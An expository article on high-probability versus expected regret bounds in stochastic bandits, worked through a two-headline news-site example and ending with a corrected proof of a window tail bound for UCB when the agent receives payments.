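# High-probability and expected regret bounds in stochastic bandits, and their use as assumptions about other learners

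## Stochastic bandits and the different quantities called regret

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice between options with unknown rewards. In each round, a player picks one of K options, receives a random reward from it, and does not learn what the other options would have given. The options are called arms, after "one-armed bandit", an old slang term for a slot machine. The player has to spend some rounds finding out which arms give high rewards, but loses expected reward in every round spent on a poor arm. Thompson's 1933 paper, the first on the problem, was motivated by clinical trials. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, list ad placement, packet routing and game-playing programs among the later uses.

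The usual measure of success is regret, the reward a player gives up by not pulling the best arm from the start. Regret is random because rewards are random and the player's choices depend on them. Most of the theory bounds average regret, which can be small even if a few runs go very badly. Those bad runs matter to anyone who only gets one run, and to a second learner whose decisions depend on the first learner's, such as a company that pays the player to pull a particular arm.

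### The model

In the stochastic bandit problem, each arm i has a fixed reward distribution with mean μᵢ, and every pull gives an independent draw from it. The gap of arm i is Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ, where μ* is the largest mean, so a best arm has gap zero. The pull count nᵢ(T) is how many times the player pulled arm i in the first T rounds, where T is the horizon. Some algorithms need to know T in advance, and those that don't are called anytime algorithms.

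*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a news site as a running example. In a simplified version, the site has two headlines for the same story and shows one of them to each visitor. A visitor clicks on the first headline with probability 0.6 and on the second with probability 0.5. A click gives a reward of 1 and no click gives a reward of 0, so the second headline has a gap of 0.1. With T = 10,000 visitors, showing everyone the first headline, which is the best choice if the click rates are known, gives 6,000 expected clicks, while showing everyone the second gives 5,000.

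### Realised, expected and noisy regret

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes regret as the gap between the cumulative reward an optimal policy could have achieved and the cumulative reward the algorithm obtained. This is fine as a first description, but it doesn't specify whether "reward" means the observed clicks or the underlying click rates, or whether regret is measured on one run or averaged over all runs.

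Realised regret uses the click rates and a single run:

R(T) = n₁(T)Δ₁ + … + n_K(T)Δ_K

For the news site, realised regret is 0.1 times the number of visitors who saw the second headline, so it is 90 if 900 visitors saw it. The gaps are constants, so all the randomness in realised regret comes from the pull counts.

Expected regret, E[R(T)], is the average of realised regret over all runs. Suppose that in 99 runs out of 100 the site shows the second headline to 900 visitors, and that in the remaining run early bad luck with the first headline leads it to show the second to 9,500. Realised regret is 90 in each good run and 950 in the bad one. Expected regret is 98.6, which is not the realised regret of any run, and it would be hard to infer from this average that the bad run exists.

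Noisy regret is Tμ* minus the total reward the player actually received. Suppose the site showed the second headline to 900 visitors and collected 5,950 clicks. Its realised regret is 90, because those choices yield 5,910 clicks on average, but its noisy regret is only 50, because it happened to get 40 more clicks than that average.

The literature does not name these quantities consistently, and the meaning of "pseudo-regret" varies most. Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, use the term for the realised sum, over arms, of pull counts times gaps. So do Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, who cite Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2009), in *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits*, as earlier work on the same quantity. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey includes the expectation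 in the definition, so pseudo-regret there is a number rather than a random variable. Reading the survey's "pseudo-regret is at most 100" with Fan and Glynn's definition would therefore mistake a bound on an average for a bound on every run.

The term "expected regret" is also ambiguous. In Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey, it compares the player with the arm that has the highest total reward on that run's draws, not the arm with the highest mean. Chance usually raises some arm's total above its expected value, so this benchmark is harder to match, and expected regret in this sense cannot in general be bounded better than order √T. Slivkins uses the clearer terms "realized regret" and "expected regret" when the difference matters.

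### What the noise does

A site that shows the first headline to every visitor plays optimally, so its realised regret is exactly zero. Its noisy regret is 6,000 minus the number of clicks, which varies from run to run. One visitor's click has variance 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Variances of independent draws add up, so the number of clicks from 10,000 visitors has a variance of 2,400 and a standard deviation of about 49. The noisy regret is therefore often about 49 above or below zero, and it is negative in about half of all runs.

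This spread grows like √T. With a million visitors it is 490, ten times as large, while the natural logarithm of T rises only from 9.2 to 13.8. Good bandit algorithms have expected regret of order log T on any fixed problem, so over a long horizon the randomness in the rewards hides how good the choices were.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues write noisy regret as realised regret minus a term they call genuine noise, which has mean zero and exceeds x with probability at most exp(−x²/(2σ²T)), where σ measures the spread of a single reward. Because the noise has mean zero, noisy regret and realised regret have the same expectation, so the choice between them matters only when studying tails. For thresholds far above √T the noise hardly matters, but below √T a tail bound on noisy regret would fail even for the perfect player. They therefore state their results for realised regret, which seems clearly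 right if the aim is to judge an algorithm. The drawback is that nobody in the game can calculate realised regret from the record, since it depends on gaps that nobody knows.

### How far an average can stray

Every algorithm below estimates an arm's mean from the average of its past rewards, so it needs a bound on how far that average can be from the mean. The standard assumption is that rewards are sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that large deviations from the mean are no more likely than under a Gaussian distribution. In Simchi-Levi and colleagues' version, the noise in a reward is σ-sub-Gaussian if, for every positive x, the probability that it exceeds x is at most exp(−x²/(2σ²)), and so is the probability that it falls below −x. Textbooks often instead require the expected value of exp(λ × noise) to be at most exp(σ²λ²/2) for every λ. Any reward that lies between 0 and 1 satisfies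 this condition with σ = 1/2. An exponentially distributed waiting time does not satisfy it for any σ.

Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of exp(−2nε²) on the probability that the average of n independent rewards between 0 and 1 exceeds the true mean by ε or more. The same bound holds for the probability that the average falls short by ε or more. After 100 showings, the chance that the first headline's average is too low by 0.1 or more is at most about 13.5%. After 500 showings, it is at most about 1 in 22,000.

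Hoeffding's inequality needs a fixed number of samples n, but in a bandit problem the number of pulls is random and depends on the rewards, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) also notes. Slivkins gives the example of an algorithm that pulls an arm in rounds 1 and 2, pulls it again in round 3 only if both rewards were 0, and then never pulls it again. If the arm has been pulled three times, the first two rewards must have been 0, so the three rewards are a biased sample.

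He fixes this by imagining a tape for each arm with T rewards already written on it, so that the j-th pull of the arm returns the reward in the j-th cell. For each fixed j, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the first j cells. A union bound over all j and all arms then covers every possible pull count.

### UCB and three other algorithms

The UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm first pulls each arm once. It then repeatedly computes an index for each arm, the arm's average reward so far plus an exploration bonus, and pulls the arm with the highest index. In Slivkins's version for a known horizon T, the bonus for an arm pulled n times is √(2 ln T / n). An arm can have a high index because its average reward is high or because the player has pulled it too few times to rule it out as the best arm, and either is a reason to pull it.

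Suppose T = 10,000 in the news site example, so 2 ln T ≈ 18.42. After 400 visitors, the site has shown the first headline 240 times and got 144 clicks, an average of 0.600. It has shown the second 160 times and got 87 clicks, an average of 0.544. Adding the bonuses, √(18.42/240) ≈ 0.277 and √(18.42/160) ≈ 0.339, gives indices of 0.877 and 0.883. Visitor 401 therefore sees the second headline, although its average is lower. If that visitor does not click, the second headline's index drops to 0.879, which is still above 0.877. If visitor 402 does not click either, it drops to 0.874 and the site goes back to the first headline.

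The bonus also limits how long this can go on. Suppose every average stays within one bonus of its true mean throughout the run, which by the tape argument fails with probability at most 2/T². Then the first headline's index never falls below 0.6, and the second's never rises above 0.5 plus twice its bonus. The site can therefore show the second headline only while twice its bonus is at least the gap, which allows about 8 ln T / Δ² showings. For a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 visitors, this is roughly 7,400 showings, or 74% of visitors, so the bound guarantees little. For a million visitors, it is about 11,000, or 1.1%.

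Explore-then-commit pulls every arm the same number of times, then plays the arm with the highest average reward for all remaining rounds. If the player chooses the number of pulls per arm without knowing the gaps, Slivkins's bound on the expected regret is of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor.

Successive elimination pulls each surviving arm in turn and drops an arm once its average plus its bonus falls below another arm's average minus that arm's bonus. Its expected regret has bounds of the same order as UCB's.

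Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean. In each round, it draws one value from each distribution, pulls the arm with the highest draw and updates the distributions using the reward. It is the oldest of these algorithms, from Thompson's 1933 paper, but according to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, the first proof that its expected regret is logarithmic came in 2012.

### One fixed problem or all problems at once

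Multiplying the limit on pulls by the gap Δ shows that UCB's regret from one arm is at most 8 ln T / Δ. For a fixed problem, this is a constant times log T, and no algorithm that does reasonably well on every problem can have regret that grows more slowly than log T. However, the constant depends on the gap and grows without limit as the gap approaches zero. Slivkins calls such a bound instance-dependent.

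Very small gaps are not actually a disaster. A player who pulls the wrong arm in every round loses ΔT, which is little when Δ is tiny. So regret is below whichever of the two limits is smaller. For two arms and T = 1,000,000:

| Gap Δ | Loss if always wrong, ΔT | UCB limit, 8 ln T / Δ | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 221 | 221 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 1,105 | 1,105 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 11,052 | 10,000 |
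| 0.001 | 1,000 | 110,524 | 1,000 |

The hardest problems have intermediate gaps, around 0.01, where the arms are too similar to tell apart quickly but different enough for mistakes to add up. Setting the two limits equal gives a worst gap of √(8 ln T / T) and a worst-case regret bound of √(8T ln T), about 10,500 in this case. This bound holds for every problem with the same constant, and with K arms it is of order √(KT log T). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that a modified UCB removes the logarithm, and that no algorithm can do better than order √(KT) over all problems.

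A log T bound is much stronger than a worst-case bound when the gap is known and the horizon is long. But calculating its value requires knowing the gap, and an outsider watching the player usually doesn't. Worst-case bounds can be calculated without the gap, but they are far too loose for easy problems.

### Why a second learner sees one run

Now suppose an advertiser wants the site to show the second headline more often and is willing to pay for it. The advertiser doesn't know the click rates either, so it can only offer payments, watch which headline the site shows, and infer how large a payment the site needs.

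In the bad run from earlier, unlucky clicks at the start lead the site to show the second headline to 9,500 of 10,000 visitors. An advertiser watching that run will wrongly conclude that the site prefers the second headline anyway and needs no payment. The site behaves sensibly in the other 99 runs, but the advertiser never sees them. Watching for longer won't reliably correct this mistake, because the rounds of one run share the same early history and so aren't independent samples of the site's average behaviour.

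A bound on expected regret limits how often such runs can happen, but only weakly. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvari (2007), in *Tuning bandit algorithms in stochastic environments*, found that, except in some very special problems, the regret of UCB-type algorithms with standard bonuses concentrates only at a polynomial rate, meaning that the probability of a run far worse than the average shrinks like a power of T rather than exponentially. The advertiser therefore needs a tail bound, which limits the probability that the site's realised regret exceeds a stated threshold, and has to budget for the runs in which it does.

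## What expectation bounds and tail bounds imply about each other

Two bandit algorithms can have the same expected regret but different tail probabilities. For example, over 10,000 rounds, a steady learner might have a realised regret of exactly 100 in every run, while an erratic learner has 50 in 95% of runs and 1,050 in the other 5%. Both have an expected regret of 100, since 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 1,050 = 100, so any bound on expected regret that holds for one also holds for the other. A tail bound can distinguish them, because the probability that realised regret exceeds 200 is zero for the steady learner and 5% for the erratic one.

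Someone who runs thousands of copies and adds up the rewards has no reason to prefer either learner. The erratic learner is riskier for the advertiser, who sees only one run, although it usually does better than the other.

### From a tail bound to an expectation bound

Suppose realised regret is at most B with probability at least 1 − δ, and no gap is larger than 1. A learner then loses at most 1 per round, so even in the worst runs its regret is at most T. Those runs have probability at most δ, which gives

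E[R(T)] ≤ B + δT.

How much the second term matters depends on how fast δ shrinks with the horizon:

| Failure probability δ | δT for T = 10,000 | δT for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 50,000 |
| T^(−1/2) | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1/T | 1 | 1 |
| 1/T² | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

If δ is fixed at 0.05, the second term, δT, grows linearly with T and eventually exceeds any sublinear B. Setting δ = T^(−1/2) makes this term √T, which preserves the order of a √T worst-case bound but is too large for a bound of order log T. With δ = 1/T, the runs where the bound fails add at most 1 to expected regret, so lowering δ to 1/T² improves the expectation bound very little.

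The conversion is often loose. For the erratic learner, B = 50 and δ = 0.05 give a bound of 550, because the formula allows for regret of 10,000 in the bad runs, but the actual regret in those runs is 1,050. Tail bounds at several thresholds give a tighter bound, because expected regret is the integral of P(R(T) > x) over x from 0 to T. For the erratic learner, this probability is 1 up to x = 50, then 0.05 up to 1,050, then zero. The integral is 50 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 100, which equals its expected regret.

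### From an expectation bound to a tail bound

An expectation bound implies a tail bound through Markov's inequality, by which the probability that a nonnegative random quantity reaches x is at most its expectation divided by x. If regret reaches x in a fraction p of runs, those runs alone contribute at least px to the average. The inequality applies to realised regret because gaps are never negative, but not to noisy regret, which can be negative.

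Suppose expected regret over t rounds is at most C times t^κ. At the threshold C t^κ itself, Markov's inequality gives a probability of at most 1, which is no information. To get anything, one has to raise the threshold to C t^κ′ for some κ′ larger than κ. Dividing then gives

P(R(t) ≥ C t^κ′) ≤ C t^κ / (C t^κ′) = t^(−(κ′ − κ)).

The tail exponent is therefore only κ′ − κ. For example, with C = 1, κ = 1/2, κ′ = 3/4 and t = 10,000, expected regret is at most 100, the new threshold is 1,000, and the probability of reaching it is at most 10%. At a million rounds, the bound on this probability falls only to about 3%.

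No argument from the expectation alone can improve on this bound. For example, a learner with zero regret in 90% of runs and a regret of 1,000 in the rest has an expected regret of 100 and reaches the threshold of 1,000 in exactly 10% of runs. The tail exponent is also limited, because regret never exceeds t when the gaps are at most 1. A threshold that grows faster than t is therefore pointless, and κ′ has to stay below 1. As a result, an expectation bound of order √t gives a tail exponent below 1/2, and even one of order log t gives an exponent below 1. A principal, meaning a player who pays another to choose particular arms, would also have to budget for the higher threshold.

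Converting the tail bound back into an expectation bound loosens it further. If regret has a 10% chance of exceeding 1,000 and is never more than 10,000, the bound on expected regret is 1,000 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 2,000, twenty times the original bound of 100.

### One failure probability or all of them

"With high probability" can mean several things. Many algorithms take δ as an input, and for these, a bound "for any δ" describes a family of algorithms, one for each δ.

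University of Washington lecture notes on bandits cover perhaps the simplest case, explore-then-commit with τ pulls of each of two arms. If the better arm has the higher average with probability 1 − δ, regret is at most τΔ with that probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, τ = ln(1/δ)/Δ² pulls of each arm are enough for rewards between 0 and 1. In the news site example, where the headlines have click rates of 0.6 and 0.5, δ = 0.05 requires showing each headline 300 times, which adds 30 to the regret. If the site then commits to the wrong headline, it loses an average of 0.1 clicks per later visitor. The bound on expected regret is therefore 77 for 10,000 visitors and about 5,000 for a million. With δ set to one in a million, each headline must be shown 1,382 times, and the bound for a million visitors drops to 138.

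A high-probability bound is stronger if it holds for the same algorithm at every δ. Suppose that, for every δ, an algorithm's regret exceeds A + b ln(1/δ) with probability at most δ. If x = b ln(1/δ), then regret exceeds A + x with probability at most exp(−x/b). Integrating this bound over all positive x gives b, so expected regret is at most A + b. This calculation doesn't apply to an algorithm that takes δ as an input, because each value of δ defines a different learner.

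Exp3.P, a randomised algorithm for rewards that an adversary may choose, can be tuned for one δ or tuned so that its bound covers every δ. As δ shrinks, the regret threshold grows like the square root of ln(1/δ) in the first case and like ln(1/δ) in the second, so the bound that covers every δ is weaker at very small failure probabilities.

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee similarly requires choosing an accuracy ε. It limits how often the learner pulls arms with gaps above ε. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an algorithm tuned to a single ε can behave arbitrarily at other accuracies. It could pull an arm with gap ε/2 forever, so its regret would grow linearly.

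*Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) proposed a guarantee called Uniform-PAC, which limits how often a learner makes mistakes larger than ε, for all ε simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. This implies a regret bound. If the learner pulls arms with gaps above ε at most C/ε² times, for every ε, its regret over T rounds is at most εT from small gaps plus C/ε from larger ones. Choosing ε = √(C/T) gives 2√(CT). Because δ is fixed, this is a high-probability bound and not an expectation bound.

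### Constant regret in most runs

How far the two kinds of bound can come apart is clearest in a result by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*. They changed UCB's exploration bonus so that it depends on δ and on the number of pulls of the arm, but not on the round number or the horizon. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of this algorithm, UCB(δ), is at most the sum over suboptimal arms of

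3Δᵢ + (16/Δᵢ) ln(2K/(Δᵢδ)).

The limit does not depend on the horizon T. For the news site with δ = 0.05, it is about 1,070 whether the site has a million visitors or a billion.

This is consistent with Lai and Robbins's (1985) log T lower bound on expected regret, because the constant limit covers only a fraction 1 − δ of runs. In the remaining runs regret can grow in proportion to time, so, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out, expected regret after t rounds might be as large as δt. For the news site with a million visitors, showing the wrong headline every time gives a regret of 100,000. If that happened in 5% of runs, it would add 5,000 to expected regret.

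The bad runs can last because, in UCB(δ), an arm's bonus stays fixed while the learner isn't pulling it. If the best arm has a bad enough start, its index can therefore remain below the other arm's permanently. In anytime versions of UCB, the bonus of an arm that the learner has stopped pulling rises slowly with the round number, so the learner eventually tries it again.

Setting δ = 1/T restores a useful bound on expected regret. For a million visitors, the limit rises from 1,070 to about 2,800, and the runs that exceed it add at most 0.1 to expected regret. The limit again depends on ln T, because ln(1/δ) = ln T.

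A learner that doesn't know the horizon cannot make this repair permanently. Dann and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear expected regret at all times and, with a fixed probability, only finitely many mistakes for every two-armed bandit with rewards of 0 or 1.

The same argument applies to the news site. Suppose that when the second headline's click rate is 0.5, the site shows it at most N times in total with probability β. Now suppose its click rate is 0.7 instead. Each click or non-click on it is at least 0.6 times as likely as before, since the probability of a non-click falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The site therefore still shows it at most N times with probability at least β × 0.6^N, even though it is now the better headline. In those runs the site loses an average of 0.1 clicks on nearly every visitor, so expected regret grows linearly.

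The slope of that line may be tiny, though. For N = 100, the factor 0.6^N is about 6 × 10^(−23). The theorem describes what happens as time goes to infinity, and by itself it is no reason to worry about a fixed δ at a realistic horizon. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* that the same limitation applies to their stronger guarantee, which bounds the gap of the arm pulled in every round.

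### One horizon, all times or every window

Some tail bounds are stated only for the horizon. Realised regret never decreases, so a bound of 1,000 at round 10,000 also holds at round 500. It is useless there, because regret cannot exceed 500 by that round.

A bound that holds at all times has a threshold that grows with t, and the probability that regret ever crosses it is at most δ. Separate bounds for each t do not immediately give this, because they may fail in different runs and their failure probabilities add up. If the bound at round t fails with probability at most 1/t², the probability that any bound fails from round 100 onwards is at most 1/99. If the limit is 1/t instead, the sum is infinite and this argument gives no useful bound.

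For regret counted from the first round, we can avoid this by checking only rounds 256, 512, 1,024 and so on, because regret never decreases. Failure probabilities of 1/t at those rounds add up to 1/128. Between two checkpoints, regret is at most the threshold at the later one, so a threshold of C t^κ at the checkpoints becomes 2^κ C t^κ at every round from 128 on. The same argument works for any positive tail exponent, with a later starting round if the exponent is small.

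This trick does not work for windows. Suppose a learner's regret is at most √t at all times. Its regret by round 10,000 may be 100, all of it from pulling an arm with gap 1 in each of the last 100 rounds. A window bound of the same form would limit the regret in those rounds to 10. Only the window bound is useful to a principal who starts a new experiment at round 9,901.

### The form used for other learners

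Analyses of a second learner therefore tend to assume a window bound with three parameters:

over any window of t rounds, regret is at most C t^κ with probability at least 1 − t^(−ζ).

Here κ is the regret exponent and ζ is the tail exponent. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) assumes this guarantee for a player who receives payments, with C > 0, ζ > 0 and 0 ≤ κ < 1. Each arm's payment must stay constant within the window. The payment counts as part of the arm's reward, so a different offer can change which arm is best, and the guarantee must therefore hold for windows starting at any round.

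They state that a version of UCB adapted to payments satisfies the assumption with κ = 1/2, ζ = 2 and C = 8√(K ln(KT³)), which requires a separate proof. With two arms and T = 10,000, C is about 60. If no gap exceeds 1, the bound is trivial for windows shorter than about 3,600 rounds, because C√t is larger than t. Over the full 10,000 rounds, it limits regret only to about 6,000, but its failure probability is just one in 100 million.

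The probability applies to each window separately. A run of 10,000 rounds contains 9,001 windows of length 1,000. With ζ = 2, the bound fails in each window with probability at most one in a million, so the probability that it fails in any of them is at most 0.9%. For the 9,901 windows of length 100, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 99%. The failure probability depends on the window's length, not on when it starts, so a short window gets a weak guarantee even when the learner has had thousands of rounds to learn.

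*Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth parameter, a waiting time W, and no window may start before W. This suits a learner that must first learn how others respond to it.

If gaps are at most 1, the three-parameter form implies an expected regret of at most C t^κ + t^(1−ζ). With ζ = 2, the second term is 1/t. Any ζ of at least 1 − κ keeps this bound at order t^κ, and any positive ζ keeps it sublinear. Conversely, applying Markov's inequality to an expected regret bound can never give a tail bound with ζ = 2.

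### From mixed choices to sampled actions

UCB picks its arm deterministically in each round, except when there are ties. Other learners assign a probability to each arm and then draw an arm from that distribution, and some regret bounds cover only the probabilities, called the mixed choice. If a learner puts probability 0.01 on an arm with gap 1 and the rest on the best arm, its mixed regret in that round is 0.01, but the regret of the arm it draws is either 0 or 1.

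The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality connects expectation bounds and tail bounds. It extends Hoeffding's inequality to sums whose terms may depend on the past, provided each term has mean zero given that past and lies within fixed limits. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) applies it to a repeated zero-sum game in which both players sample their actions and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The learner has m actions, and its regret is measured against the best fixed action in hindsight.

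Sampling changes this regret in two ways. The payoff of the sampled actions differs from the average payoff of the mixed choices, which adds at most 2√(2T ln(2/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The opponent's sampled actions also change how well each fixed action would have done. A union bound over the m actions limits this effect to 2√(2T ln(2m/δ)), again with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Together they give

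sampled regret ≤ mixed regret + O(√(T ln(m/δ))).

For T = 10,000, m = 2 and δ = 0.05, the extra terms come to about 1,135.

Realised regret in a stochastic bandit is easier to handle because the gaps are fixed and the comparison with the best arm involves no sampling, so only the learner's own draws matter. With gaps of at most 1, the extra term is √(T ln(1/δ)/2), or about 122 for the same T and δ. Setting δ = t^(−ζ) keeps a tail exponent ζ over t rounds and makes the term √(ζ t ln t / 2). Adding this term preserves a bound of order √t up to a logarithmic factor, but not a regret exponent below 1/2.

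That loss comes partly from the inequality, which allows for the same amount of randomness in every round. A learner that rarely gives bad arms much probability has little randomness in its regret. Freedman's inequality uses the variance, which reduces the extra term from 122 to about 26 when the mixed regret is at most 100. Neither inequality shows that the mixed regret is small. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis take the mixed choices as given, so a learner that sees only its own payoffs still needs a separate regret bound for its mixed choices.

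## Proving a polynomial tail bound for UCB and other standard algorithms

The window assumption is only useful if real algorithms satisfy it. Scheid and colleagues set out to prove that a version of UCB does. Their agent, the player who receives payments, first pulls each arm once. From then on it pulls the arm with the highest index, which is

average reward + 2√(ln(KT³)/n) + payment on offer for that arm,

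where n is the number of times it has pulled the arm so far. Mean rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the noise is 1-sub-Gaussian. The claim is that regret over any window of t rounds is at most 8√(Kt ln(KT³)) with probability at least 1 − 1/T². Since t is never larger than T, this probability is at least 1 − 1/t², so the regret exponent κ is 1/2 and the tail exponent ζ is 2.

The claim is true if payments aren't too large, but the printed proof mishandles the random pull counts. The proof below avoids this mistake.

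### Every average close to its mean

The right starting point is Slivkins's tape argument, which fixes each arm's rewards before the game begins. This makes no difference to the agent, who has to choose an arm before seeing its reward.

Now take one arm and one fixed count n. The noise has to be sub-Gaussian in the textbook sense, E[exp(λ × noise)] ≤ exp(λ²/2) for every λ, because this condition carries over to sums of independent rewards. Applying Markov's inequality to the exponential of the summed noise, with λ = ε, gives

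P(average of n rewards exceeds the mean by at least ε) ≤ exp(nε²/2 − nε²) = exp(−nε²/2).

If ε is the bonus, 2√(ln(KT³)/n), the exponent is −2 ln(KT³) and the probability is at most 1/(K²T⁶). The same bound holds for an average that is too low, so the probability that the average is off by more than ε in either direction is at most 2/(K²T⁶).

There are K arms and at most T possible pull counts for each, so a union bound over all KT combinations gives a total failure probability of at most 2/(KT⁵). Outside this failure event, every average the agent could compute lies within one bonus of the arm's true mean, however the agent arrived at its pull counts. We call this the good event, and the rest of the proof is deterministic given that it holds.

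### What one round can cost

Let a* be the best arm in some round, counting the payment on offer, and let A be the arm that the agent pulls. Write v for an arm's mean reward, p for its payment and b for its bonus. On the good event,

v(a*) + p(a*) ≤ index of a* ≤ index of A ≤ v(A) + p(A) + 2b(A).

The left inequality holds because the average for a* is at most one bonus too low. The middle one holds because UCB chooses the arm with the highest index. The right one holds because the average for A is at most one bonus too high, and the index adds another bonus. The regret in this round is therefore at most 2b(A), which equals 4√(ln(KT³)/n).

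The agent knows the payments exactly, so they enter the index at their true value. They can change which arm is best, but they add no estimation error. If the agent had to estimate the payments too, the exploration bonus would have to cover that error.

The inequality compares arms under a single round's offer, so the previous round's offer doesn't matter. Scheid and colleagues' assumption requires constant payments within a window, but the bound for UCB doesn't. The principal could change its offer every round, even in response to the agent's choices, as long as it can't see the agent's future rewards.

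### Adding up a window

Suppose the agent pulls arm i a total of mᵢ times during the window and had already pulled it at least once. The counts n at those pulls are then at least 1, 2, 3 and so on up to mᵢ, so the sum of 1/√n over them is at most

1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√mᵢ ≤ 2√mᵢ.

The bound also holds for windows that start late, because an arm's earlier pulls only make n larger and the terms smaller. The sum over 100 pulls is about 18.6 when the count starts at 1, but about 1.4 when it starts at 5,000. The agent's averages exclude payments, so what it learned under old offers stays valid under new ones.

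By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of √mᵢ over K arms is at most √K times the square root of the sum of the mᵢ, which is √(Kt). The worst case is a window in which the agent divides its pulls equally. Multiplying everything together gives

4√ln(KT³) × 2√(Kt) = 8√(Kt ln(KT³)).

The assumption allows each window its own failure probability. For this UCB agent, the same good event covers every window, so the probability that the bound fails in at least one window is at most 2/(KT⁵).

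### The mistake in the printed proof

Scheid and colleagues fix a sequence of arms and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the rewards, conditional on the agent having pulled that sequence. But the agent chose the sequence in response to the rewards, so conditioning on it changes the distribution of the rewards.

For example, take two arms with equal means, Gaussian rewards, no payments and T = 1,000,000. Suppose the agent pulls each arm once and then arm 1 another 10,000 times in a row. By the end, arm 2's bonus is still about 13, while arm 1's has fallen to 0.13. The agent can only have gone so long without pulling arm 2 if arm 2's single reward was almost 13 below arm 1's average. Given this sequence, an error far above 4.6 in arm 2's average is practically certain, but the printed inequality limits the probability of an error above 4.6 to 1%.

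Such sequences are extremely rare, so the conclusion still holds. But the printed argument works only if the inequality holds for every sequence, which it doesn't.

The printed union bound also creates a smaller mismatch. It runs over rounds as well as counts, so the resulting interval contains ln(2KT⁴) and is slightly wider than the bonus the agent uses. With tapes, the union over rounds is unnecessary, and the exact Gaussian-type bound leaves ample slack.

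Chen and colleagues mistakenly treat the error of an average after a random number of pulls as Gaussian with a known variance, which is true only for a fixed number of pulls. The same union over counts repairs their proof but makes the constants slightly larger. Simchi-Levi and colleagues instead start from a regret threshold x, show that at least one arm must account for a large share of it, and sum the probability of this over all possible pull counts. This takes more work, but it gives a probability for every x instead of for one threshold.

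### The forced first pulls

In the first K rounds the agent pulls each arm once, whatever the principal offers. The inequality for a single round doesn't apply to these rounds, because the agent doesn't yet have an average for every arm. *Lecture 18* (Krishnamurthy, 2017) adds K to the regret bound, since without payments each of these rounds adds at most 1 to the regret.

The bound of 8√(Kt ln(KT³)) already covers these rounds. If an arm's first pull falls inside the window, its remaining pulls contribute at most 2√mᵢ − 1 to the sum, rather than 2√mᵢ. This leaves 4√ln(KT³) for the forced pull, or about 26 for ten arms and a million rounds. If payments are at most 1, a forced pull adds at most 2 to the regret.

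Large payments break the claim, and Scheid and colleagues' assumption allows payments of any size. Suppose the principal offers 1,000 for arm 10 in the first round. The agent pulls arm 1 anyway and loses at least 999, but the bound for a one-round window is 167. Either capping the payments or starting windows after round K solves this.

### How long a window has to be

For K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, ln(KT³) is about 43.7 and the bound is about 167√t. If no gap exceeds 1, regret over t rounds is at most t, so the bound is informative only for windows longer than about 28,000 rounds. Over the full million rounds, the bound is about 167,000, or 0.17 per round.

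Part of this is waste. The good event fails with probability at most 2 × 10⁻³¹, but the claim only needs 10⁻¹². A narrower bonus would be enough, and rewards between 0 and 1 allow a narrower one still, because they are 1/2-sub-Gaussian. The same proof then gives:

| Rewards | Bonus | Bound on window regret | Shortest useful window | Bound for all 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-sub-Gaussian | 2√(ln(KT³)/n) | 8√(Kt ln(KT³)) | 28,000 | 167,300 |
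| 1-sub-Gaussian | √(2 ln(2KT³)/n) | √(32Kt ln(2KT³)) | 14,200 | 119,300 |
| Between 0 and 1 | √(ln(2KT³)/(2n)) | √(8Kt ln(2KT³)) | 3,600 | 59,600 |

So a principal who knows that the agent's rewards are clicks can use windows about an eighth as long, provided the agent also uses the narrower bonus. Narrowing the bonus further would start to reduce reliability, since it also controls the tail.

The bound is looser still on easy problems. On the good event, UCB with the original bonus pulls an arm with gap Δ at most about 16 ln(KT³)/Δ² times, by the same argument that limited how often the news site shows its worse headline. With nine suboptimal arms, all with gap 0.5, and no payments, regret over the million rounds is then at most about 12,600. But the principal doesn't know the gaps, and its own payments change them, so it has to plan with the larger bound.

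### Explore-then-commit

Explore-then-commit needs a simpler argument because it makes only one decision. The number of exploratory pulls per arm, m, is fixed in advance, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly and there is no need for tapes or a union over counts. For rewards between 0 and 1, every average is within

r = √(ln(2K/δ)/(2m))

of its mean with probability at least 1 − δ. The arm with the highest average then has a gap of at most 2r, so regret is at most Km + 2rT.

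With ten arms, a million rounds and δ = 10⁻¹², the best m is about 5,350. The regret bound is then about 160,500, and a third of it comes from exploration. In general, this method gives regret of order T^(2/3) (K ln(K/δ))^(1/3), as in Krishnamurthy's proof.

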